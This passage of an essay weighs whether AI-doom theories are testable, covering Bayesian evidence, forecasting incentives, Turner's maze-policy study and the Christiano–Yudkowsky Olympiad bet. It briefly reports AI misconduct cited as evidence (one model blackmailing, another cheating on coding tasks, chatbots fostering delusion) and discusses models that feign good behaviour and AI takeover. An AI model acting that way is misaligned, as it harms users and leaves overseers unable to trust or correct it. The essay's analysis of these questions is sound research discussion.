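One reader thought Ngo was trying to take a shortcut by criticizing expected utility theory for its lack of successful predictions without saying how he expected it to fail when applied to AI. Until he did, the reader wasn't much moved by the criticism. Ngo answered that this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. By the same standard, we would have to believe in deep theories linking advanced AI to capitalism, symbolic logic and ethics until somebody refuted each of them. He said that being asked how expected utility theory was wrong about AI felt a little like being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about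 the economy, given that money flows.

Ngo seems right about who bears the burden of proof. But his argument only shows that readers should withhold belief from someone who offers neither a full explanation nor a prediction. If someone can explain a claim step by step, in terms that other people can apply and get the same answers, they have met his first request and don't need to offer a prediction as well.

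### A prediction about bacteria

Another commenter responded to the challenge with a real prediction. A bacterium may be able to turn substance A into substance B, which uses energy, and also to turn B back into A. The commenter predicted that it won't do both at once, because that would waste the energy.

Expected utility theory extends this to any number of reactions. It implies that, at any given time, we can give each substance a value such that the cell shuts down any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If the two reactions above ran together, A plus the energy would have to be worth no more than B, and B no more than A. Both can hold only if the energy is worth nothing, which can't be right for a living cell that is short of it. Anyone could spot the waste with two substances, but across hundreds of reactions we could use the theory to find waste that nobody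 would notice by eye.

The commenter hadn't seen any experimental results on this and expected a few exceptions. Cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or respond quickly, especially when signaling, and the simple model doesn't capture the value of doing so.

People then argued about what a failed prediction would mean. The commenter had said it would probably lead biologists to something useful the cell was doing that they hadn't yet understood. A reader objected that the theory would then survive whatever happened. The commenter answered that the claim about what biologists would find was also a prediction. If they investigated the anomaly and found nothing, it would be "a very big strike" against expected utility theory. Someone else compared the theory to thermodynamics, which limits how efficient a heat engine can be. If an inventor showed him an engine that beat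 the limit, he would look for a hidden source of energy before giving up thermodynamics, although enough such engines would eventually convince him that the theory was wrong.

This is a reasonable way to defend a theory if its defender says in advance what people will find when they look, and they are able to look. An astronomer who saw a planet stray from its predicted path could propose that a second planet was pulling on it, and other astronomers could then search for the second planet. The same defence is worthless if nobody can ever examine the hidden cause.

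But the prediction does little to support Yudkowsky's larger argument. The commenter conceded that it is trivial for anyone who understands the theory well, since it amounts to saying that organisms don't waste resources. Most biologists would probably have expected much the same of bacteria. Confirming the prediction would show that the theory has content, which is part of what Ngo wanted to know. It wouldn't show whether an AI company's training methods produce a system that plans in the same way, or what it would be planning for.

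### The charge of unfalsifiability

Critics of MIRI have since stated the complaint more strongly. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by present methods will develop goals alien to ours and, once powerful enough, kill us while pursuing them. The critics wrote it for Mechanize, a company whose work some people say endangers the world, so they have a stake in the question.

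Barnett and his co-authors don't expect anyone to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. But they consider Yudkowsky and Soares's theory about present training methods functionally unfalsifiable if it "only makes predictions about future superintelligent AIs" and none about earlier systems.

It isn't clear that the condition holds. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour in existing AI systems, including blackmail by one model, regular cheating on coding tasks by another, and chatbots that drive users to delusion. They write that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviours are all rare and distinctly human, and fit a theory of human drives better. Both sides treat the behaviour of current systems as evidence about the theory.

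Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory most naturally predicts AIs that plot to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing so. If they are right, the theory does make a prediction about current systems, and the evidence so far is against it. This conflicts with their charge that the theory can't be tested. They reconcile the two charges by accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of deciding afterwards that the theory had always been compatible with the evidence, which is a complaint about how people interpret their own past claims.

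Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour in chatbots because companies keep training chatbots until they sound friendly. A chatbot's friendliness therefore tells us little about what is going on inside it. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same argument would apply to a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies, since a poisoner would bring cookies too.

Both points are correct but limited. A poisoner and a kind colleague are about equally likely to offer you a cookie, so the offer is little evidence of which one you're dealing with. We eat the cookie because we already know that hardly any of our colleagues are poisoners. We have long experience with colleagues but none with superintelligent AI, so we can't use the comparison to decide how suspicious of such an AI to be to begin with.

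### What the arithmetic allows

Likelihood ratios multiply across independent observations. If one theory gives an event a 90% chance and its rival gives it 50%, each occurrence favours the first theory by 1.8 to 1. Five independent occurrences favour it by about 19 to 1, enough to raise someone's confidence in it from 5% to about 50%. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.1/0.5, which favours the second theory by 5 to 1 and cancels almost three successes. But if a company tests five versions of the same chatbot and they all pass or fail for the same reason, the five results count as little more than one observation.

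When two theories make the same predictions until AI becomes very powerful, the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 and we should keep our starting odds. A sceptic who gave the pessimistic theory 5% and a believer who gave it 95% should both keep those numbers. The lack of a near-term prediction therefore doesn't make the theory less likely. But no event in the meantime can justify either person's confidence, so both have to defend their starting odds by argument.

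If a blackmailing chatbot is evidence for the theory of alien drives, then a run of models that never did anything of the kind would have been evidence against it. One of MIRI's critics on LessWrong made this point more generally, noting that MIRI's researchers seemed to have become more confident over the years. If they did so because of what they observed, then other observations would have made them less confident, and their theory was testable all along. Someone disagreed, replying that a mathematician can learn something overnight without observing anything new. That's true, and it could explain some of the increase in confidence, but people who say they changed their minds by reasoning alone can't also cite the blackmail as evidence.

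### Is falsifiability symmetric?

In the same discussion, a defender of MIRI argued that falsifiability is symmetric. On this view, it makes no sense to call a single theory unfalsifiable. We can only say that two theories make the same predictions, which makes them equally unfalsifiable. MIRI's pessimism and the more sophisticated kinds of optimism make the same predictions until it is basically too late, so a critic who rejects the pessimism as unfalsifiable would have to reject the optimism too.

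Another commenter disagreed and gave the example of two theories about whether Jesus will come again. If he comes tomorrow, that refutes the theory that he won't, but if he doesn't, neither theory is refuted. The defender replied that each day he doesn't come still counts slightly against the theory that he will.

They were using "falsifiability" in two senses. In the textbook sense, it isn't symmetric, because a single event can logically contradict one theory while no event can contradict its rival. In the sense of evidence, it is symmetric, because any observation that favours one theory by 1.8 to 1 counts against its rival by the same amount. The second sense is more useful for deciding what to believe, since one observation hardly ever refutes a theory.

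The defender's conclusion depends on the two theories making the same predictions in the meantime, and they may not. Suppose a pessimist expects a 5% chance of catastrophe in each of the next ten years, and an optimist expects 0.1%. Each year without a catastrophe favours the optimist by 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05 to 1. After ten such years, the evidence favours the optimist by about 1.65 to 1, which counts slightly against the pessimist. The same decade wouldn't count against a pessimist who didn't expect AI to become dangerous until after it. So whether a quiet decade counts against someone depends on the dates they gave, and if they gave none, they can choose dates afterwards to fit what happened.

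It also matters which rival view a claim is compared with. Some of MIRI's defenders point out that pessimists made plenty of predictions that separated them from people who thought human-level AI was impossible in our lifetimes, or that AI would remain a set of simple tools. The pessimists deserve credit for the predictions that came true. But many optimists now expect powerful AI too. They disagree with the pessimists about whether it will kill us, and the pessimists' success against the older sceptics is no evidence on that question.

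Turner complained in the LessWrong thread that a theory is weaker if it allows anything to happen before takeoff. The arithmetic supports him when the theory is supposed to describe the present, because someone who gives 50% to everything loses by a likelihood ratio of 1.8 to 1 each time an opponent says 90% and is right. But a theory about superintelligence may imply nothing about next year's chatbots, and someone who holds it can forecast those the same way as everyone else. That person and the opponent then give the same probabilities, so neither gains on the other.

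Yudkowsky has said, roughly, that he and Christiano found it hard to disagree about the near future because his own story looked like business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, Christiano's looked like smooth change until the world ends smoothly, and both tended to predict the next few years by extending straight lines. Christiano thought they were unlikely to agree about everything until advanced AI arrived, because Yudkowsky's view seemed to him to make bad predictions about lots of everyday events. Their one weak bet doesn't settle who was right, but the fact that they found one is a reason to be careful with the claim that a theory has no near-term consequences. Often nobody has looked very hard for them, and the person who holds the theory is rarely the most eager to look.

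### The Ponzi scheme

In his 2024 dialogue *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky attacks the idea that the more falsifiable theory deserves more belief. In it, a spokesperson for a fund run by Bernie Bankman tells the public that past investors have all received 144% of their money back after two years, so future investors will too. An Epistemologist suspects a Ponzi scheme, in which the fund pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The spokesperson calls this theory unfalsifiable because the Epistemologist can't say whether the scheme will collapse within the next two years.

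The Epistemologist answers with the example of a coin that he thinks is fair and you think always lands heads. If he is right, the next toss has a 50% chance of refuting you, while neither result could refute him. That is no reason to assume that every coin you pick up in the street always lands heads. He calls being easy to falsify "a convenient property for a belief to have", but a true belief may be hard to falsify.

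A theory that is hard to refute can still lose to a more specific rival whose predictions keep coming true. Suppose one theory says a coin is fair and another says it always lands heads. If the coin lands heads ten times in a row, the evidence favours the always-heads theory by 1,024 to 1. The fair-coin theory allowed every possible sequence, so it gave this one a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

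The fund's repayments work in the same way, only more slowly. Suppose an honest fund has a 99% chance of paying its investors in any two-year round, and a Ponzi scheme has an 80% chance. After five successful rounds, the evidence favours honesty by about 2.9 to 1. If you began by thinking that a fund with such steady high returns was 20 times as likely to be a fraud as not, fraud would still be about seven times as likely. The record does matter, but it can't establish the fund's honesty as the spokesperson wants, because both theories led us to expect repayments.

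The 20 to 1 figure needs a basis, though. Several readers objected that a competent empiricist would look beyond Bankman's own record and find that reliable returns of 20% a year are very rare, while Ponzi schemes are fairly common. That would be enough to expose him, with hardly any abstract theory. Yudkowsky applies the story to AI by imagining models clever enough to know what we want to see and show it to us. If such models exist, we could learn very little from their good behaviour. This makes the pessimistic theory consistent with the evidence, but it doesn't show how likely the theory was to begin with. Fraud statistics answer that question for Bankman, but we have nothing similar for AI because there is no record of earlier superintelligences that turned out to be honest or fraudulent.

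Readers also disagreed about whether anyone makes the spokesperson's argument. One looked for people claiming that AI must be safe because it hasn't destroyed us yet, and found none. Someone then suggested the Mechanize essay, but the reader thought it was a poor match because, unlike the spokesperson, Barnett and colleagues don't dismiss all reasoning about the future. They argue at some length about whether AI training resembles evolution, and whether we will get more than one chance to make a powerful AI safe.

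They are doing what the Epistemologist recommends, which is to argue about how the world probably is and not let anybody end the conversation by appealing to the rules of science. Yudkowsky's parable is a good reply to someone who uses unfalsifiability to end an argument, but it doesn't answer someone who wants to know why Yudkowsky is so sure.

### Endpoints and paths

MIRI's more direct answer to the complaint is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. Barnett called this a cop-out on LessWrong, before he and his colleagues wrote their essay. He thought MIRI gave no good reason for reversing the usual pattern in forecasting, where the near future is easier to predict than the distant future.

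Other people in the discussion readily found cases where an outcome is easier to predict than how or when it comes about. You can't predict which moves a strong chess program will play against you, but you can be confident that it will win. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is about one in a billion billion. Chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction more easily than its intermediate steps.

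The principle is sound, and Barnett agreed that there are such cases. But all of these forecasts rest on things that people have tested many times. We trust the chess program because it has beaten so many humans, and we know the half-life because physicists have measured it on other atoms. We can also make intermediate forecasts about the atom, which has a 50% chance of decaying within the first minute. Another participant pointed out that climate scientists who make projections for 2100 also make them for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky to look for it beforehand.

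Barnett's objections to the chess example are mostly about whether AI is like chess. The example assumes that humanity will compete against a single opponent, that the opponent wants to win, and that winning involves killing us. These are the points in dispute, and a chess program's record can't settle them.

A different commenter gave a better comparison. People who saw birds fly had good reason to think that humans could build flying machines, long before anybody knew how or when. Similarly, human brains show that intelligence is physically possible, and it would be strange if we happened to be as intelligent as anything can be. The commenter thought this justified caution even without near-term predictions. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to the much stronger claim that doom is more than 80% likely this century unless the world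 pauses AI development.

Whether the lack of a near-term prediction counts against a claim seems to depend on how confident the claim is. To say that something is possible and dangerous, you need an example and a plausible argument, and it's no great failing if you can't say what will happen next year. To say that it is more than 80% likely, you have to rule out most of the ways things could go differently, including the kind of surprise that overtook Yudkowsky's earlier argument about self-improving AI, which he still thinks was correct about its own subject. The more confident the claim, the more reason a reader has to ask how the reasoning behind it has been tested. The test doesn't have to be a forecast about the next AI model, but somebody has to have applied the same reasoning to a case where they could find out that they were wrong.

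## Do researchers choose predictions that are safe?

Tournament forecasters mostly answer questions that somebody else wrote, but a theorist whose critics want testable predictions usually chooses what to predict. The theorist may be tempted to choose predictions that are very likely to come true even if the theory is false.

### A good score on a useless question

For any given question, forecasters get their best expected Brier score by saying what they believe. If you think an event has probability *p* and you announce *q*, your expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)², where lower is better. The second term is zero when you announce your belief. If you believe 30% and say so, you expect a score of 0.21, but if you say 10%, you expect 0.25.

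The first part, *p*(1 − *p*), depends only on the event, so honest reporting doesn't reduce it. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and close to zero for a nearly certain event. A forecaster can reduce it only by picking a different question.

Suppose a theorist can publish one of two forecasts, and a rival theory also implies a probability for each event.

| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the theory | 97% | 30% |
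| Probability under the rival | 96% | 5% |
| Theorist's expected Brier score if the theory is right | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Evidence if the event happens | 1.01 to 1 for the theory | 6 to 1 for the theory |
| Evidence if it doesn't | 1.33 to 1 for the rival | 1.36 to 1 for the rival |
| Expected evidence for the theory if it is right | 0.002 bits | 0.47 bits |

A *bit* is one doubling of the odds, so a likelihood ratio of 2 is worth one bit and a ratio of 8 is worth three. The evidence a question should produce is the average of the bits for each outcome, weighted by the probability the theory gives that outcome. For claim A, this is 0.97 × log₂(0.97/0.96) + 0.03 × log₂(0.03/0.04), or 0.0145 − 0.0125, which is 0.002. For claim B, it is 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.05) + 0.70 × log₂(0.70/0.95), or 0.775 − 0.308, which is 0.47. Claim B should therefore yield more than 200 times as much evidence as claim A,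 even though claim A's score is about seven times better.

The difference in evidence grows with the number of forecasts. If the theory is right, thirty independent forecasts like A should have an average Brier score of about 0.03, which is very good, but they would typically raise the odds on the theory by only about 4%. Thirty forecasts like B should average about 0.21, hardly better than saying 50% every time, but would typically favour the theory by more than 10,000 to 1.

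Claim B is also unpleasant to publish. Even if the theory is right, there is a 70% chance that the theorist will have warned of something that doesn't happen. Comparing the theorist's score with the rival's on the same question would remove most of the problem, though the rival has to commit to a number too. If the theory is right, the theorist's expected lead is the square of the gap between the two probabilities, which is 0.0625 for B and 0.0001 for A.

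### Skipping the hard questions

On many forecasting sites, people can choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score, and whose current average is *p*(1 − *p*), should answer only questions whose probability is below *p* or above 1 − *p*, even when they know the true probability exactly. Someone with an average of 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9) should skip everything between 10% and 90%, including claim B at 30%. A forecaster with an average of 0.04 who answers claim B at 30% is certain to make their average worse, because they will score either 0.09 or 0.49.

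Some competitions score people against the crowd instead, but this creates other problems. Suppose the crowd puts an event at 5% and you are certain it won't happen. You can beat the crowd by only a few thousandths of a point, while good forecasters tend to beat it by 0.05 or more per question. If the site averages these margins, a good forecaster does better to skip the question. If the site adds them up, you gain by copying the crowd on questions you know nothing about. One of the two authors, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that a newcomer who just copied the crowd's median there could reach the top 100 within a few months.

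Sempere and Lawsen concede that skipping questions isn't always bad, since it may lead forecasters to spend their effort where it helps. Tetlock gives similar advice in his rules for superforecasters. Sempere and Lawsen's proofs establish that the incentive exists, but not how many people act on it. It can affect even people who aren't cynical because, as they point out, users may treat a flawed score as feedback on how well they are doing. A researcher who notices that their long shots lower their average may sincerely conclude that they should make fewer.

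### What reputation does to professional forecasters

Professional forecasters often can't choose the question, but they can choose how far their answers differ from everyone else's. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) compares two theories of how they do this. In one, forecasters compete in a contest where only the winner gets a prize, so they exaggerate their differences from one another. In the other, they want the market to think they are well informed. The version published in 2006 concludes that if the market expects honest forecasts, these forecasters will shade theirs towards what people already expected. Once the market understands their strategy, the shading disappears but the forecasts become imprecise. A critic might see similar imprecision in alignment writing.

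Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputation theory in a laboratory. Some participants made reports, and others judged how well informed the reporters were by checking the reports against the truth. As the theory predicts, reporters were more likely to be truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. People are most tempted to give the expected answer when it is clear what that answer is. The standard theory did not predict two other patterns in the results.

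Studies of analysts who forecast company earnings suggest that standing out can harm their careers, at least for beginners. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even when their accuracy was the same. The 1998 working paper had already found that older analysts strayed further from the consensus than younger ones. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more likely from analysts who had been accurate before, had more experience and worked for larger brokerages.

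Bold predictions don't always reflect what people think, though. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Owen Lamont, an economist who had worked for a forecasting firm, studied two decades of year-end forecasts in *Business Week*. He found that economists made more radical forecasts as they grew older and more established, and that their accuracy got significantly worse. He told *The University of Chicago Magazine* that forecasters aren't aiming for accuracy and that "what they get paid for is their reputation".

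His result may not be general. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradicted his. Its author thought a difference in method between the two surveys could explain this. But Mitchell and Pearce also found signs that a forecaster's position matters. On the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists, independent forecasters seemed to make more radical predictions than those at financial institutions.

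Reputation can therefore push forecasts towards or away from the consensus, depending on who is forecasting and what their audience rewards. If alignment researchers respond in the same way, newcomers will stay close to what their colleagues already believe, famous theorists will feel freer to make startling claims, and neither group will say exactly what it thinks. But the comparison is loose, because an analyst plays safe by moving a number towards the consensus on a question other people care about, whereas a theorist can play safe by choosing a question nobody cares about and answering it honestly. None of these studies looked at that way of playing safe.

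### Why success can mean so little

The psychologist Paul Meehl spent decades arguing that his field's theories kept passing weak tests. Meehl (1967) compared psychology with physics, where a more precise experiment is a harder test of a theory. Suppose a physical theory predicts that some quantity is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the instrument is accurate to within 10 points, a worthless theory has about one chance in five of seeming right by luck. If it is accurate to within one point, the chance falls to about one in fifty.

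Many psychological theories predict only that one group will score higher than another. Two groups hardly ever have exactly the same average on anything, so a large enough study will find a difference. About half the time, that difference will go in the predicted direction even if the theory has no merit. A small study would miss most of these differences, so a worthless theory would usually fail. Better experiments therefore make the test easier to pass. Even if a true theory were certain to pass, passing would favour it over a worthless one by only 2 to 1.

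Meehl (1978) wrote in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* that evidence neither refutes nor supports theories in the softer parts of psychology, and that they "merely fade away as people lose interest". He partly blamed an excessive reliance on significance tests, which check whether chance alone could easily have produced a difference. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), he listed ten factors that distort the results of these tests, often by a lot and in opposite directions, and concluded that the usual literature review is close to uninterpretable.

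One reply, which goes back to David Lykken in 1968, is to test a theory on several of these weak predictions at once. If each success favours the theory by 2 to 1, ten independent successes favour it by 1,024 to 1. The approach depends on the successes being independent. Meehl criticised it, but other psychologists have defended it.

Weak predictions also occur in alignment research. Suppose a theorist predicts that future AI models will sometimes deceive their users. The more people test the models, the more likely they are to find an example, even if the theorist's explanation of *why* models deceive people is wrong. It would be riskier to predict how often models will deceive users, or in which situations they won't.

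### The mouse and the cheese

Turner, the alignment researcher who complained about untestable theorising, has tried to do testable work himself. In 2023, he and two junior colleagues studied a small neural network that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the maze's top-right 5-by-5 area, and the mouse learned to reach it almost every time. Turner wanted to know what the mouse would do when the cheese could be anywhere.

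He was testing *shard theory*, his group's view that training gives an agent many small goals, or "shards", that become active in different situations. On this view, the mouse would have learned several goals instead of one fixed objective. It might, for instance, be drawn to the cheese when the cheese was near and to the top-right corner otherwise.

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner posted a long list of questions before publishing any results and invited readers to give their own probabilities. He promised to share the findings whether or not they were impressive. He wrote that he didn't think someone who made a wrong prediction was "worse" than someone who hadn't bothered to predict, and that anyone who answered would earn some of his respect. This is close to the opposite of a Brier score, because it rewards people for answering difficult questions.

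The questions were not safe, at least for the readers answering them, because their answers varied widely. Four readers estimated the chance that the network had a single objective it planned around at 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. Only one of the four thought the network most likely had several context-dependent goals, as shard theory suggests. Two preferred "something else weirder".

Some of the variation came from the wording. One question asked for the probability that "we will conclude" that the network combined a cheese-seeking policy with a corner-seeking one. Several readers gave it between 60% and 85%, while another joked, "conclude what you want%". The answer to such a question depends partly on the theory's supporters, because they are the ones drawing the conclusion.

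One of the questions appeared to distinguish shard theory from its rivals. According to what the group called "classic" reasoning about agents that learn from reward, only the length of the path to the cheese should matter, because a longer path delays the reward. Shard theory suggested that straight-line distance would also matter, even when the path length was the same. Turner had proposed testing this before the project began.

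*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reported that straight-line distance did matter. The group fitted a statistical model to the mouse's behaviour in 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. It predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese 83.3% of the time, against 69.1% for always guessing that it would. As shard theory predicted, the mouse was less likely to go for cheese that was further away in a straight line, after allowing for the length of the path. The group also expected the mouse to be more likely to choose the cheese if the mouse was near the top-right corner when it had to decide, but the fitted model showed the reverse. Their later analysis treated this as a statistical artefact. The paper version, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), says that the network pursues several goals that depend on context.

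Peli Grietzer, one of Turner's two colleagues, reanalysed the data more carefully and found only weak evidence for the distance result. The two distances were so closely correlated that their effects were hard to tell apart, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, his model predicted just as well without the straight-line distance. He added that Turner would no longer have made it a headline result. He also thought some simple but clever version of the rival view might still predict the mouse's behaviour, although he doubted it.

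Other people could also have made the same prediction without shard theory. The first reader to respond to the list said that straight-line distance from the cheese would matter and distance through the maze wouldn't. His reason was that this type of network applies the same filters to every part of the image, and he didn't mention shards. He did warn that he had talked to the team a little about their results. Another reader gave the straight-line effect a 70% probability. If ordinary knowledge of neural networks leads you to expect the same result, the result is at most weak evidence for shard theory, even though "classic" reasoning got it wrong.

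Turner thought the project as a whole refuted very confident versions of the claim that training selects for goals that maximise reward. A reader asked whether anyone actually believed those versions. Predictions often look riskier than they are because the rival view is one nobody holds. Claim B tests a theory well because the rival view gives it a 5% chance. If nobody holds that view, we should instead compare the theory with what its real opponents expect.

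One reader did challenge shard theory, predicting that as agents became more capable, a model of them as pursuing a single goal would become simpler and more accurate. He offered an even bet that a stronger learning algorithm, trained on the same mazes, would get the cheese more than 90% of the time. Turner said this would somewhat surprise him, so they did disagree, but he added that the result wouldn't much strengthen or weaken shard theory's claims about language models. The bet would have been much less informative about the systems that people worry about than about mice in mazes.

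Turner made his boldest forecast after his group found that they could make the mouse mostly ignore the cheese by subtracting one fixed set of numbers from the network's *activations*, the intermediate results it computes. Having seen this work in only a few mazes, he put 60% on a similar method being able to change a language model's values quickly. He lowered this to 35% after some failures, then raised it to 65%. When Anthropic later released "Golden Gate Claude", a chatbot whose behaviour the company had changed by editing its activations, Turner claimed to have been "extremely prescient".

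He probably deserves some credit. A 60% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.24, so someone who cared mainly about their average score would not have published it. But we can't tell how much credit, because nobody wrote down a rival forecast at the time. His success favours his view over that of informed sceptics by 6 to 1 if they would have said 10%, but by only 1.2 to 1 if they would have said 50%.

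### Can't readers see that a prediction is trivial?

A trivial prediction gives readers something definite, and it does no harm when they are experts who are paying attention, because they will notice that it is trivial and ignore it. When Yudkowsky told Ngo that people will want some things more than others, Ngo saw at once that almost any theory would predict this.

But a reader can't recognise a trivial prediction from the forecast alone, because its triviality depends on what the rival expects. The theory gives claim A 97%, and if the rival gave it 10%, the same forecast would be worth about 3 bits, more than six times as much as claim B. The people who most need a track record are outsiders who don't know what the rival expects. They will see thirty correct predictions and an average score of 0.03, and they won't be able to tell whether the forecaster was brilliant or chose easy questions.

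Trivial predictions can also make a theory seem to have met the demand for testable predictions when it hasn't. A theorist who has published a list of trivial predictions can point the next critic to it, and the critic then has to explain why they don't count, which takes much longer than asking for a prediction.

A commenter on Turner's list suggested a better request. The commenter was pleased that the group had recorded its predictions, but asked whether it had also written down what it expected if a given assumption was true and what it expected if the assumption was false. Otherwise, someone whose prediction fails can easily explain the failure away and keep the assumptions they like best. This takes more work, and the commenter admitted that it could get complicated. For shard theory, it might not yet be possible. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a later study of the same network, still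 calls the mechanistic definition of a shard an open question, and until you can say what a shard is, it is hard to say what you would expect to see if there were none.

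## Does the demand pull research toward problems that can be checked soon?

The demand for predictions would do more harm by changing which problems people work on than by leading theorists to publish only safe predictions, because those theorists may still be working on the right problems. Some alignment questions resolve within a year or two, but others may not resolve until AI is already dangerous. Researchers who have to keep producing forecasts have a reason to avoid the questions that will take longer to resolve.

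### How it would happen

The *streetlight effect* is named after an old joke in which a drunk man looks for his keys under a street lamp. When a policeman who has been helping him asks whether he is sure he dropped them there, the man says he dropped them in the park, but the light is better here.

Suppose a researcher has two ideas. The first is about how next year's language models will respond to a certain kind of training, and she could publish a forecast about it that resolves in six months. The second is about whether an AI much cleverer than its makers would let them correct it, and no event in the next few years bears on that. When she posts the first idea, readers argue about the result, but when she posts the second, they ask her for a prediction. Noticing that the first earns her useful replies and a track record can be enough to draw her toward it, even if she never decides that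 the second matters less. Newcomers who haven't yet chosen a topic will notice this too.

Forecasting sites provide a small example of people avoiding slow questions. In 2022, a commenter opened a market on Manifold about an event that might not resolve until 2025. One trader thought the price was badly wrong but complained that betting against it would lock up money for years. Someone replying for the site agreed that it isn't worth tying up money in a long question when you could be trading on shorter ones. For example, if a share costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if some event happens within four years, and you think the event is 90% likely, your expected return is 50%, or about 11% a year. If you can make 20% a year on questions that resolve next month, you will leave the long question alone, and its price will stay wrong. The site was considering small interest-free loans and other ways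 to compensate traders for the wait.

Researchers tie up years of their careers instead of play money, and nobody lends them those.

### The Olympiad bet

The market was about the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky that Turner remembered as weak and beside the point. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. In November 2021, the two agreed to bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest it entered.

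Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16% that an AI would win the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI systems. He then noticed that its rules required entrants to publish their AI's code beforehand, which he thought was a foolish obstacle, and said he meant that the technical capability would exist. Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds, revised his guesses considerably, and ended at 8% for a gold medal and 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests. He pointed out that if Yudkowsky wanted more credit for being right, he should publicly name a higher number, so that Christiano would get more credit if it didn't happen. Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16% after emailing him.

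The credit follows from the likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky gave a 16% probability to an AI winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%, so a win would favor Yudkowsky by a factor of 2, which is one bit. If no AI won, the ratio would favor Christiano by 0.92/0.84, or 1.095, which is about 0.13 bits.

Neither side could expect much evidence from this bet. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, the expected evidence in his favour was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or 0.05 bits. If Christiano's 8% was right, the expected evidence in his favour was about 0.04 bits. Claim B in the previous section's table offered 0.47 bits, roughly ten times as much, without a four-year wait.

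Some readers thought even one bit was too large an update. Christiano had first written that if he and Yudkowsky started with equal weight as experts, a gold medal should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight, and four years without one should give Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. One reader would have used ratios of about 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano moved the sentence to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as advice. He said that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people really want to know whose model of AI is right.

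Christiano also said beforehand that a gold medal would lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard, or very abrupt, takeoff from 30% to about 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds, which fits the one bit he was offering Yudkowsky. He would also take a gold medal as a sign that he was too sure of his overall picture of the future. On the same numbers, four years without a gold medal should have lowered his 25% only to about 24%.

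Then he listed the bet's limits. He called it mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was little evidence about the nature of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, or about whether people can forecast AI by extending trends, because there was hardly any trend to extend. It also couldn't show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields or whether huge investment will come before the most dangerous AI, because few people had invested in theorem proving and it had little economic value. He thought plenty of other questions did bear on these matters, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't been able to find one they disagreed on.

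Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for a clean disagreement that would resolve before "the end of days", but found none. Christiano wanted claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could also make some surprising predictions. Yudkowsky recalled suggesting several events that seemed to him more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect the $10 trillion until after humanity had faced the danger. He was willing to bet on growth, and offered 25% on four straight years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was ending, so Christiano would have had to pay him at the last moment, under rather arbitrary conditions. Christiano added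 that worldviews don't usually get falsified "so much as modestly undermined".

This is a clear case of the streetlight effect. Two people who disagreed about existential risk looked for a question they could settle, found that the relevant ones would resolve too late, and bet on a school mathematics contest instead. Both understood the bet's limitations, and Christiano published them himself. It's hard to argue that the bet harmed either man's research. But two well-informed people who were trying hard still ended up with a question far from their subject, which suggests that good intentions are not much protection against this effect.

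They drifted again when they chose the event. Christiano's most confident belief was that the hardest Olympiad problems, especially the ones that fit no standard pattern, are very hard for machines. A gold medal is a noisy test of that belief, because an AI would have four contests to enter, and in some years a contestant can win gold by solving four of the six problems. A reader who had won a silver medal and later served on the jury of a harder contest thought that in 2015 a program with special-purpose solvers might have scored 35 of 42 points without coming close to solving the last problem. Christiano agreed that the test was noisy, but his rule for identifying the hardest problem was also noisy, because it relied on the problem's number and topic.

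### The gold medals

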